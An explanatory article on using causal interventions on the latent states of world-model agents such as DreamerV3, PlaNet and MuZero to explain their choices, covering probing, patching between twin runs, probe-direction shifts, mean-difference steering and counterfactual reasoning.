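# Causal interventions on world-model latent states to explain agent choices

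## What is a world-model agent, and what is an intervention on its latent state?

A world-model agent is a program that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, given its own actions, and uses its predictions to decide what to do. The learned predictor is its world model. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used a single configuration of the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. They report that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

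A world model summarises its observations in a latent state, a vector of internal variables that comes between the camera image and the action. A researcher can pause the program, overwrite part of that vector, resume the program and see whether the agent acts differently. This change, called a latent edit, leaves the weights (the parameters set by training) unchanged. Researchers hope to use such edits to explain particular choices. If an agent swerves, but no longer does so when the researcher deletes an obstacle from its latent state, the obstacle was probably the reason. How far that inference holds depends on the make-up of the state and exactly what the researcher changed.

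### Why the agent needs a latent state

An agent can seldom tell from a single image what to do next. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many places, and each may require a different action. This is called perceptual aliasing. Murphy therefore distinguishes the state of the world, which the agent does not see; the observation, which may be noisy or partial; and an internal state, which the agent updates from its previous value, the last action and the newest observation. An agent could in principle store every past observation, but that takes a lot of memory and time. It could also track an exact probability for every possible state of the world, but Murphy calls that computation "wildly intractable", so practical agents learn an approximation.

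Suppose an agent moves down a corridor that forks, with a reward at the end of each branch. A few steps before the fork, its camera shows a box blocking the right branch. At the fork, the box is out of view, and the agent turns left. One plausible explanation is that its latent state still represented the box on the right, and that this caused the turn. But the agent might also have turned left because it found more reward on the left during training, or because it turns left at every fork.

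Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, reserves the term "latent world model" for systems whose state holds information beyond the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. A record of the unseen box would be information beyond the current observation. The agent in the corridor may not have such a record, and if it does, the record may not affect its choice.

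### One step of a recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, designed it for an earlier agent, PlaNet. They split the latent state into a deterministic part and a random part because either one alone had a defect: purely deterministic transitions cannot represent several possible futures, and purely random ones make it hard to retain information over many steps. DreamerV3 keeps the split, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of latent world models. With x_t for the image at step t and a_t for the action, its equations are:

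```
memory         h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
posterior      z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
prior          ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
decoder        x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)
reward         r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
continuation   ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)
actor          a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)
```

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and f, q, p and π stand for neural networks. The memory line has a plain equals sign because the update is deterministic. Each step begins with this update, in which f combines the previous memory, the previous code and the last action into h_t. Before the new image arrives, the dynamics predictor uses h_t alone to compute the prior, a probability distribution over the codes that the image might produce. Once the image x_t arrives, the encoder computes the posterior from h_t and x_t, and the code z_t is drawn from the posterior. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024)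 also calls these DreamerV3 outputs the prior and the posterior. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, where they refer to an estimate before and after the evidence.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes how DreamerV2 computes the prior and the posterior from the same h_t, so any difference between them reflects the new image. When the box first comes into view, the prior may give it little weight, while the posterior can encode it. One step later, f incorporates the posterior's code into the memory. At the fork, the image no longer shows the box, so any record of it must come from h_t.

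*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes h_t as carrying memory and z_t as capturing uncertainty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) instead describes z_t as an encoding of the current image that incorporates the learned dynamics. These descriptions are compatible, but neither cleanly separates the roles of h_t and z_t. Since z_t depends on h_t and feeds into h_{t+1}, a fact about the box may be encoded in both.

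The remaining outputs of the world model shape the state during training. The decoder reconstructs the image, and two further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training also draws the prior and posterior together, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

```
L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) || p(z_t | h_t) ])
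L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) || sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ])
```

The operator sg blocks gradients through the term inside it, so L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior and L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior. Hafner and colleagues weight L_dyn at 1 and L_rep at 0.1, so training mainly adjusts the predictor to match the evidence. Neither loss has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat, a unit of information.

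With a trained prior, the model can run without images by using ẑ_t in place of z_t, producing a sequence of predicted states called an imagined rollout. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) used such rollouts to train the first Dreamer's actor, the network that maps the latent state to an action. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come, and this estimate supplies the actor's training signal. When DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it samples from the actor without first comparing imagined left and right turns at the fork. PlaNet uses decision-time planning, choosing each action by comparing predicted futures at the moment of choice, so an edit to its latent state affects its actions through those predictions.

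### Reading a quantity from the state, and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to read a named quantity from the latent state. For the corridor, a researcher would collect latent states from many runs, label each one "box" or "no box", and fit a classifier. High accuracy on fresh runs would show that the latent state contains this information, but not that the actor uses it. Because the decoder has to reconstruct whole images, training favors storing details even if they have no bearing on action. Kim lists treating probe results as evidence of planning among the field's evaluation mistakes.

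Experiments on language models support this. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's internal representation and measured how its word predictions changed. As a control, it removed an equal number of random dimensions. Some properties mattered to the predictions, but high probing accuracy did not mean that later parts of the network used the information.

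Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both kinds of test to world models of Atari games. In an IRIS model trained on Breakout, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect) and the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99. Zhang then shifted the hidden state along the probe's direction by increasing amounts. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, and Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

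That claim seems too strong. Pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction is likely to disturb the output more, and the controls that Zhang lists (raw pixels, a random model, shuffled labels) test the probes, not the edits. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it. The experiment did not measure an agent's actions either.

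*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) uses a more demanding test on models that solve a puzzle cube. The experimenters used probes to overwrite the model's representation of the cube's state with a different state, and counted a success only when the model's next move was a good one for the substituted state. The move therefore had to match the specific edit, which would rarely happen with a generic disturbance.

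Removing information and inserting it also test different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes removal as a test of whether information is causally relevant to behaviour, and transferring a component from another input as a test of whether that information is sufficient to produce that behaviour. In the corridor, removal would mean erasing the box from a run that had one, and insertion would mean writing a box into a run that had none.

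### Interventions and counterfactuals

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes models in which an equation sets each variable from the values of other variables and from background conditions, called U. In the theory of causation, to intervene on X, written do(X = x), is to replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave every other equation unchanged. An RSSM fits this scheme unusually well because it is already a list of equations. Its random draws play the part of U, and do(h_t = h*) means skipping the memory update at one step and writing in h*. Researchers can read an RSSM's equations from its code, whereas economists have to guess at the equations in their models.

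A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case where something else actually happened. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes an interventional probability as P(y | do(x)) and a counterfactual one as P(y_x | x', y'). The second is the probability that y would have occurred if X had been x, given that X was actually x' and the outcome was actually y'.

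To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the actor turns left with probability 0.9 when the latent state contains the box, and with probability 0.3 after an edit removes it. These probabilities are interventional facts about the agent. A counterfactual question concerns a single run: given that the agent turned left, would it have turned right without the record of the box? Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and compute the new outcome. Suppose the program turns left whenever a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below the probability of a left turn. The observed left turn implies that u was below 0.9. With the same u, the agent would turn left after the edit only if u were below 0.3. The chance that this run would have ended in a right turn is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

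If the program logged u, the answer is definite. With u = 0.5 the agent would have turned right, and with u = 0.2 it would have turned left anyway. Pearl points out that epidemiologists cannot settle such questions by experiment, because they cannot test the same patient both with and without the treatment. A researcher can make that comparison with a simulated agent if they can restore the saved state and reuse the random numbers. "It turned left because of the box" is a claim about one run, so an average over thousands of edited runs supports it only indirectly.

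### Three places to make the change

A researcher who wants to take the box away can do so in the environment, in the observation or in the latent state.

Changing the environment means deleting the box from the simulator and running the episode again. The agent then processes real images of an empty branch, and the latent state it reaches without any editing is the native counterfactual. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of state as a reference for its edits. Singh and colleagues also base their explanations for users on changes to the environment, generating an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to prefer another action. The weakness of this method for explaining the agent's choice is that deleting the box also removes its shadow and may slightly change the agent's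 path to the fork. A right turn would show that something in the latent state carried the difference, since the actor reads nothing else, but it wouldn't show what that was.

Changing the observation means painting the box out of the camera image while leaving it in the corridor. The agent may then turn right and hit it. This separates what the agent sees from what is there, though a badly retouched image may be unlike anything in training. The distinction also matters when researchers train world models. *Do-JEPA* (2026) starts from one saved simulator state, runs it forward under two actions and trains the model on the difference between the two latent futures. The paper attributes better predictions of what actions cause to this intervention on the world rather than on what the model sees.

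To change the latent state, the researcher waits until the agent reaches the fork, then rewrites the part of (h_t, z_t) that represents the box, without changing the corridor or the image. Only this change addresses the proposed explanation directly, because the explanation is about a representation. It also requires the most knowledge. The researcher has to find the part that represents the box, alter it without altering other information in the state, and avoid creating a state that the model could never have reached.

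### What would support the box explanation, and what would count against it

Once the box is removed from its latent state, the agent should behave as it does in ordinary runs without a box, which may not mean turning right every time. If it turns left in 30 per cent of those runs, the edited agent should turn left about 30 per cent of the time. If it turns left in 95 per cent of runs with or without a box, the box explains little about the turn, and no edit to the latent state can change that.

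*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a four-part test for language models that also applies well to world-model agents. The information must be present in the model; removing it must impair performance; the impairment must exceed that from removing the same amount of random information; and adding the information back must bring performance close to its original level. In the corridor example, the measure of performance is which branch the agent chooses. A probe should find a record of the box in the latent state, erasing that record should shift the agent towards the right, random edits of equal size should not, and restoring the record should bring back the left turn. The evidence would be stronger if writing a box into the left-hand branch sent the agent right, since a habit of turning left could not produce that result.

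Suppose instead that the researcher erases the record of the box and the agent still turns left. This counts against the explanation, but only if the erasure worked. A copy of the record may survive in z_t, or in a part of h_t that the edit missed. The researcher can check for this by training a new probe on the edited states, although a probe that finds nothing may be too weak to detect a surviving copy.

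A change of direction can mislead as well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful intervention may do "collateral damage" to the rest of the representation, which makes it hard to attribute the change in behaviour to the property of interest. If the agent turns right after the edit but also bumps into walls, the edit probably removed more than the box. A harder problem, which the paper also raises, is that two explanations may have equal causal effect. If erasing "box on the right" and erasing "dark patch on the right" both send the agent right, the researcher cannot tell from these edits which of the two the actor responds to. Distinguishing them would require runs where the two properties occur separately, say with a white box in one and a harmless dark stain on the floor in another.

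## Through which parts of the agent can an edit change its choice?

An edit can change an action only if the program uses the edited variable, directly or through other variables, to compute that action. World-model agents compute many variables that they never use to choose actions. The code shows which variables they do use, and these differ between agents that learn in imagination and agents that plan at the moment of choice.

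### Agents that learn in imagination

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 acts by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", and the actor reads only h_t and z_t. A researcher could therefore delete the decoder, the critic, the prior, and the predictors of reward and continuation from a trained agent without changing how it acts. The prior isn't needed because the agent draws z_t from the posterior.

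They do matter during training. Starting from a state in its stored experience, the agent imagines a rollout with a horizon of 16 steps and computes a target return for each step, working backwards from the end:

```
R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1} ],    with R_T = v_T
```

Here r_t is the predicted reward, c_t indicates whether the episode continues, v_t is the critic's estimate and γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards. λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined rollout instead of the critic. Training raises the probability of actions whose returns exceed the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of the others. Predicted rewards therefore influence behaviour only by changing the actor's weights during training, so editing them after training stops has no effect on the agent's choices. DreamerV3 normally trains while it acts, so an experimenter has to switch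 training off, or an edited reward could change the weights.

Only some edits to transitions can change the agent's choice. The memory update runs at every real step, so a change to its output reaches the actor, but the prior's predictions are used only in imagination. For example, a researcher can make a trained DreamerV3 imagine a right turn at the fork and decode the result into a video of the agent hitting the box. The video may accurately show what the world model predicts, but the agent did not use that prediction when it turned left, so changing it would not change the turn.

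Dreamer 4, the newest version listed on Hafner's website, keeps this separation in a different architecture. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the RSSM with a transformer, a network in which the elements of a sequence (tokens) draw on one another through attention. They trained it to predict video, then added small output networks, or heads, for actions and rewards. Finally, they improved the policy head, Dreamer 4's actor, by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The method they describe does not use search at run time.

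The new architecture changes where an edit can act. In Minecraft, the transformer has a context of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so erasing the box from the current frame's representation may leave it available in earlier ones. The policy and reward heads read from agent tokens, which receive information from the image representations but pass none back. Editing an image representation can therefore change both the predicted video and the action, whereas editing an agent token can change the action but not what the model predicts will follow from a given action.

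In the last phase of training, Hafner and colleagues froze the transformer and updated only the policy head and a value head. The agent therefore computes the same internal states from the same inputs before and after this phase. If an experimenter made the same edit in both versions and their actions responded differently, the difference would have to come from the policy head.

### Agents that plan at the moment of choice

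PlaNet has an RSSM, like the first Dreamer, but no actor and no critic. Hafner and colleagues instead had it choose actions with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the world model forward along each one from the current latent state, and adds up the predicted rewards. It refits the distribution to the best-scoring sequences, draws a new batch and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the first action of the average sequence, then discards the plan and searches again at the next step. This is called model-predictive control.

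PlaNet chooses actions by summing predicted rewards, so an edit can change its choice through the current latent state, the predicted transitions (including the prior, which Dreamer does not use when acting) or the predicted rewards. Editing the decoder has no effect on the choice because PlaNet plans without generating images. Rewards beyond the planning horizon have no effect either.

Hafner and colleagues later compared the two designs on 20 control tasks with image inputs. The first Dreamer averaged 823, against 332 for PlaNet. A learned actor also does not need to run a search at every step. These advantages help explain why an agent with a good predictive model may not use it when choosing actions.

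MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari, has a policy network and also searches. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it acts. It encodes the current situation as a latent state and grows a tree of possible action sequences from there. A dynamics network predicts each next latent state and reward. Another network assigns each new state a value, which stands in for rewards further ahead, and a policy prior, which gives a probability for each action. (This prior over actions is unrelated to the RSSM's prior over codes.) At every node z, the search follows the action a with the highest score:

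```
Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a))
```

Q is the estimated return, N is the number of visits so far, π is the policy prior, and c starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. The agent then picks an action at random, favouring the actions that the search visited most at the root. An edit can change this choice through the root state, the dynamics, the rewards, the values or the policy prior.

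TD-MPC2 is also a planner. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimising trajectories with a learned latent model, so its predictions affect its actions. Kim groups it with MuZero among the models that keep only information relevant to reward and value. Such a model may not represent the colour of the box, in which case a researcher could not edit it there.

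Some newer planners work with predicted images. Nvidia's DreamDojo generates video of what a robot's motor commands would do, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* lists model-based planning among its uses. If a planner scores the generated frames, an edit to a predicted image can change the action, which was not possible in PlaNet. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide planning between an upper model, which proposes states that the agent could reach from its current one, and a lower model, which works out the actions to get there. They report a 135 per cent improvement over model-predictive control with a single-level world model. An edit to the upper model should change where the agent heads, while an edit to the lower one should change only how it moves.

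### A worked example: 5 for left, 4 for right

Suppose a planner at the fork predicts a return of 5 for turning left and 4 for turning right, so it turns left. A researcher lowers the predicted reward in the left branch by 2 and changes nothing else. The predicted return for left is now 3, so the planner turns right. If the researcher had lowered the reward by only 0.5, the return for left would have been 4.5 and the planner would still have turned left.

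In PlaNet, the edit has to cover every imagined sequence that enters the left branch. If the researcher lowers the reward on only one, the search is likely to find an almost identical sequence that still scores 5. The edit also has to stay in place on the next step, because PlaNet will plan again then and may turn back without it.

The same edit does not change how a Dreamer-style agent acts. The actor receives the same h_t and z_t, so if it turned left with probability 0.9 before, it still does. The new reward can affect its behaviour only through retraining. Once the critic had adjusted, it would value the fork at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. A left turn is worth 3, which is 0.1 less, and a right turn is worth 4, which is 0.9 more, so training would make right turns more likely. But retraining changes the actor's weights, so the intervention is no longer just a latent edit and the researcher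 is studying a different agent.

MuZero may turn left or right, depending on how long it searches. In an example with the returns divided by ten, left is worth 0.3 and right 0.4 after the edit, and the policy prior gives left a probability of 0.95. If the two estimated returns stay fixed, the formula above sends about 85 of the first 100 visits to the left, and MuZero will probably still turn left. After 1,000 visits, left has received only about 380, and MuZero is more likely to turn right. The edit changed the predicted outcome in both cases, but the short search did not overcome the prior.

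### What each edit tests

Researchers can answer different questions about an agent by editing different parts of it. The table shows which edits can change the next action of a trained agent with fixed weights.

| Edited part | Question | DreamerV3 | PlaNet | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent state | What does the agent take to be the case? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transition | What does it expect to follow? | Through the memory update only | Yes | Yes |
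| Predicted reward | What does it count as good? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value of a state | How good does it expect things to be from there on? | No | Has none | Yes |
| Actor or policy prior | What is it inclined to do anyway? | Yes | Has none | Yes |

If the reward on the left comes from coins, an edit can lower the predicted return from 5 to 3 in two ways. It can change the transition so that the model predicts fewer coins, or change the reward predictor so that it gives less reward for the same coins. Either edit makes a planner go right. The first tests whether the planner turned left because it expected coins there, and the second tests whether it turned left because of the reward it predicted for them. MuZero's dynamics network outputs the next state and the reward together, so a researcher who wants to change only the reward must leave the predicted state unchanged.

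A value estimate reflects both what the agent will probably encounter and how much reward that brings. If lowering the estimate reverses the agent's choice, that doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Edits to the current state have the widest effects. Writing a box into MuZero's root state can change the predicted transitions, rewards and values, as well as the policy prior. If MuZero then turns away, it is evidently responding to the edited state, but not necessarily because it predicts a collision. To test this, the researcher can repeat the edit while holding the policy prior at its original values. If MuZero no longer turns away, the changes to predicted transitions, rewards and values were not enough to cause the turn without the change to the prior.

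### When an edit has no effect

Suppose a researcher suspects that a Dreamer agent avoids the right branch because it predicts a penalty there. The researcher sets the predicted penalty to zero, and the agent still turns left. This was certain to happen, because the actor chooses from the latent state and doesn't use the predicted reward, so the result doesn't explain the choice. Nor does it show that the penalty was irrelevant, since the actor may have learned from imagined penalties to turn left whenever its latent state contains a box. The predicted penalty could therefore explain how the actor learned to turn left, even if it had no effect at the moment of choice.

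A very large edit is a useful first check. Setting the reward on the left to minus 1,000 should make a planner go right if it uses that reward at all. If the action probabilities stay exactly the same, with the same random numbers, the researcher has probably edited a part that the agent doesn't use. This check helps show which parts of the program can affect the choice, but explaining why the agent made its original choice requires a realistic edit.

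If the large edit changes the choice but the realistic one doesn't, the part can affect the choice, but something outweighs the realistic change. The gap between the options may be too wide, or the policy prior too strong. Discounting can also shrink an edit's effect before the agent compares the options. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing a reward ten steps ahead by 2 lowers the return by only about 0.7, too little to reverse a choice between options with returns of 5 and 4.

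### Are MuZero's predictions accurate enough to explain its choices?

MuZero compares predicted outcomes before it acts. Its model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so a predicted latent state does not have to match anything that the agent later observes. Explaining a left turn by saying that the right branch would have brought less reward assumes that the model's predictions are roughly correct, and this training gives little assurance that they are.

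He and colleagues tested those predictions in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. From a given state, they ran the same sequence of actions in the real environment and in the learned model, then compared the discounted rewards. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

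They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. This affects explanations of the form "left rather than right", because the rejected option is often one the agent rarely tries. The 4 for right may be badly wrong even if the 5 for left is roughly accurate.

To measure how much the model contributes to good decisions, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside the learned model, so that the search had to rely on the model's own predictions. When they also removed the policy prior, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by steering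 the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

A false prediction can still be the reason for MuZero's choice. If the model wrongly predicts 4 for the right branch and the agent turns left because of that prediction, the error explains the turn. He and colleagues measured the predictions' accuracy but did not edit any of them, so their results are evidence against explanations based on what would really have happened on the right, and much weaker evidence against explanations based on what the model predicted.

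Evidence on whether the predictions made a difference at all varies by task. The unmodified MuZero agents, with their value networks in place, played substantially better with search than with the policy prior alone in all three environments. But He and colleagues cite work by Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most domains searching at evaluation time did not significantly improve on the policy network. Search helps more in Go. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, reports that in Go the learned model supported searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training, whereas in Atari the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move.

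For a single decision, a researcher can start by comparing the search's top action with the policy prior's top action. If they differ, the predicted rewards and values must have changed the choice, and editing them can show which ones mattered. If they agree, the agent might have chosen the same action without searching, so the researcher needs to find an edit that reverses the choice before explaining it by predicted outcomes.

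## How is a latent state edited?

An edit changes some of the numbers in a latent state, but nothing in the state marks which of them represent the box. The researcher has to find those numbers and choose new values for them. The values can come from another run, from labelled examples or from a search. With s for the state that the researcher edits and s° for the state at the same step of another run, the four simplest edits are:

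```
copy the whole state     s' = s°
swap a subspace          s' = s + Rᵀ(R s° − R s)
shift along a probe      s' = s + α ŵ
add a mean difference    s' = s + γ (m_without − m_with)
```

### Copying from a twin run

In the corridor, the researcher saves the simulator's state just before the box comes into view, then runs it twice, once with the box and once without. Both runs use the same actions and random numbers, so they reach the fork at the same moment and in the same place. There, the researcher copies h_t and z_t from the run without the box into the run with it, and lets the actor choose. The method's only assumption is that the box and its consequences are the sole difference between the runs.

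DreamerV3's actor reads only h_t and z_t, so copying both from the twin run into the original must reproduce the twin's action probabilities. If the agent turns left with probability 0.9 in the original run and 0.3 in the twin, the copy must bring the probability to exactly 0.3, and any other result means there is a bug. The researcher learns something new only by copying part of the state. If copying h_t alone brings the probability to 0.35, while copying z_t alone brings it only to 0.85, then most of what matters for this choice is in h_t.

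Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, present WorldModelLens, an open-source tool for such experiments. It records the internal values of one run, overwrites chosen values in another, and replays the rest of the run. It scores a copy by how much of the gap between the two runs it closes:

```
recovery = (patched − original) / (twin − original)
```

Copying h_t alone would score (0.35 − 0.9) / (0.3 − 0.9), or about 0.92. The tool limits scores to between 0 and 1, so an edit that made the agent more likely to turn left would score 0, the same as an edit with no effect. The probabilities are therefore worth reporting as well.

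Copying only some of a model's internal values can fail to change its action, even when those values matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) moved either the agent or its goal, then copied internal values between the original and altered runs of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. Copying at a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs, whereas copying at all layers always did. The layers that were not copied probably still held enough information about the original situation to determine the action.

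Swapping a subspace is a more selective way to copy. The rows of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other. R s gives the state's coordinates within the subspace, and Rᵀ writes the new coordinates back, leaving everything outside the subspace unchanged. The method assumes that a flat subspace represents the box and little else. A researcher can estimate R from the differences between many twin runs, or train it, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. The subspace can be small; Liu and Chen, for example, patch velocity using only four dimensions.

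### Shifting along a probe direction

A researcher can edit a latent state along a probe direction without a twin run at the moment of the edit. The researcher first trains a linear probe, w·s + b, to output 1 when there is a box on the right and 0 when there is none. The edit then adds αŵ to the state s, where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. If w has length 0.5, each unit of α changes the probe's output by 0.5. If the output at the fork is 0.9, setting α to −1.8 brings it to 0.

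The edit is calculated to make the probe's output zero, so that zero does not show that the box is gone from the latent state. The actor may use a different direction from the one the probe found. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanied boxes in its training data. For example, if the agent usually slowed down near boxes, the edit could also change the agent's represented speed.

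Zhang applied this method to IRIS, which divides each Atari frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. Zhang also probed DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. The probes used 10,000 frames per game, and their R² scores at the best layer for Breakout were:

| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
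|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The paddle scores are weak evidence about the models, since a probe on raw pixels does equally well. The models do make the ball's position easier to read. In Pong, linear probes recovered it with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. But a linear shift will not work everywhere. At one stage of DIAMOND's decoder in Breakout, a nonlinear probe for the ball scored 0.91, but a linear one scored −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average, so there was no single direction along which to move the ball.

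Zhang reports edits for IRIS only, at layer 5. The size of the shift had a correlation of about 0.97 with the change in prediction, measured by KL divergence, for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position, and the paddle. Shifts in a random direction might have produced a correlation as high. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in almost any direction, and an exact quadratic sampled at even steps from zero also has a correlation of about 0.97 with the size of the shift.

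At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, about 16 times smaller. Zhang takes this to suggest that the model relies more on the paddle. It could also mean that a shift of 40 is larger, relative to how much ordinary states vary, along the paddle's direction than along the ball's. Scaling each shift by that variation would make the comparison fairer.

Zhang measured only the size of the change, but *STAGE* (2026) shows that a large change can go in the wrong direction. In 100 cases, the experimenters swapped the object that OpenVLA, a robot-control model, had to act on, and copied one layer's state from the swapped case into the original. The action moved by 1.135 on average, not much less than the 1.290 that separated the two unedited actions. But it moved towards the swapped case's action in only 37 per cent of cases, and the average distance to that action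 rose slightly, to 1.344. *STAGE* presents this as a preliminary check.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a measurement that accounts for direction. It uses the same random noise in each run, converts the predicted commands into the path of the robot's arm, and compares the original, edited and reference paths.

### Adding a difference of means

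For this edit, the researcher separately averages the latent states from many runs with a box and many without, then adds the difference between the two averages, scaled by γ, to the state at the fork. The method assumes that the two groups of runs differ mainly in whether they have a box, and that removing the box changes every state in the same way.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, used this method to make robots cope better with disturbances. They ran world-action models, which predict both the future scene and the robot's actions, on matched inputs such as clean and noisy camera images. They subtracted the internal values of one run from those of the other and averaged the differences. They then added this average to the model's internal values while the robot was working.

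A fixed addition ignores how strongly a feature is already present, so it can overshoot. Hong and colleagues therefore also built a version with feedback, WA-LQR. It measures the feature's current strength along the direction v and makes a correction in proportion to the shortfall:

```
shortfall  = target − v·s
correction = K × shortfall × v
```

The matrix K comes from a control theory formula that trades off the remaining error against the size of the correction. The formula assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes, and the network did so in the researchers' tests.

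Hong and colleagues measured how often the robots completed their tasks. With noisy images, the model Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 26.7 per cent of trials unedited, 67.3 per cent with the fixed addition and 58.7 per cent with feedback. With a rotated camera, the corresponding figures were 46.0, 49.3 and 59.3 per cent. On noisy images, both edits lowered the success rate of another model, LingBot-VA, from 59.0 per cent to 38.0 with the fixed addition and 56.0 with feedback. The researchers had predicted this difference between the models, because a simple linear classifier could separate disturbed from undisturbed inputs inside Cosmos-Policy but hardly at all inside LingBot-VA.

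These experiments go further than Zhang's because they measure behaviour, and disturbing a model at random is unlikely to raise its success rate. However, they mainly compared the edits with no edit and with a prompt split into subtasks, not with random directions of the same size. They also concern general disturbances, so they show that edits can change what a robot does but don't explain any one of its choices.

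### Searching for the smallest change

A researcher can also start from the choice and search for an edit that reverses it. Let M(s) = log π(left | s) − log π(right | s), which is positive while the agent prefers left. The search looks for a short change δ that removes this preference:

```
minimise  ‖δ‖² + λ max(0, M(s + δ))
```

The method starts with no change and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the total most. A larger λ puts more weight on changing the choice relative to keeping the edit short. If the agent prefers left by 0.9 to 0.1, M is log 9, or about 2.2. If M falls by 4 for each unit moved in the steepest direction, an edit of length 0.55 is enough to bring M to zero.

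The search requires an actor with usable gradients, such as a neural network. The edit is designed to reverse the choice, so the reversal isn't evidence for any explanation. The researcher still has to find out what the edit changed, which may be nothing recognisable. Similarly, a change to an image's pixels too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel it. The reverse world model of Singh and colleagues instead searches for a different picture of the world, which a person can at least look at.

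### Editing codes and tokens

Many latent states are partly discrete. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a DreamerV3 model whose code z has 32 variables with 16 categories each. Each variable is a row of fifteen 0s and one 1, so adding a small vector produces an invalid code.

One solution is to replace selected variables with those from a twin run. Another is to edit the logits, the scores from which the model computes each category's probability, and resample the code with the same random numbers. Both assume that the chosen variables represent the box and little else. The 32 variables allow about 3 × 10³⁸ (16³²) combinations, so mixing variables from two runs can easily produce a code the model has never encountered.

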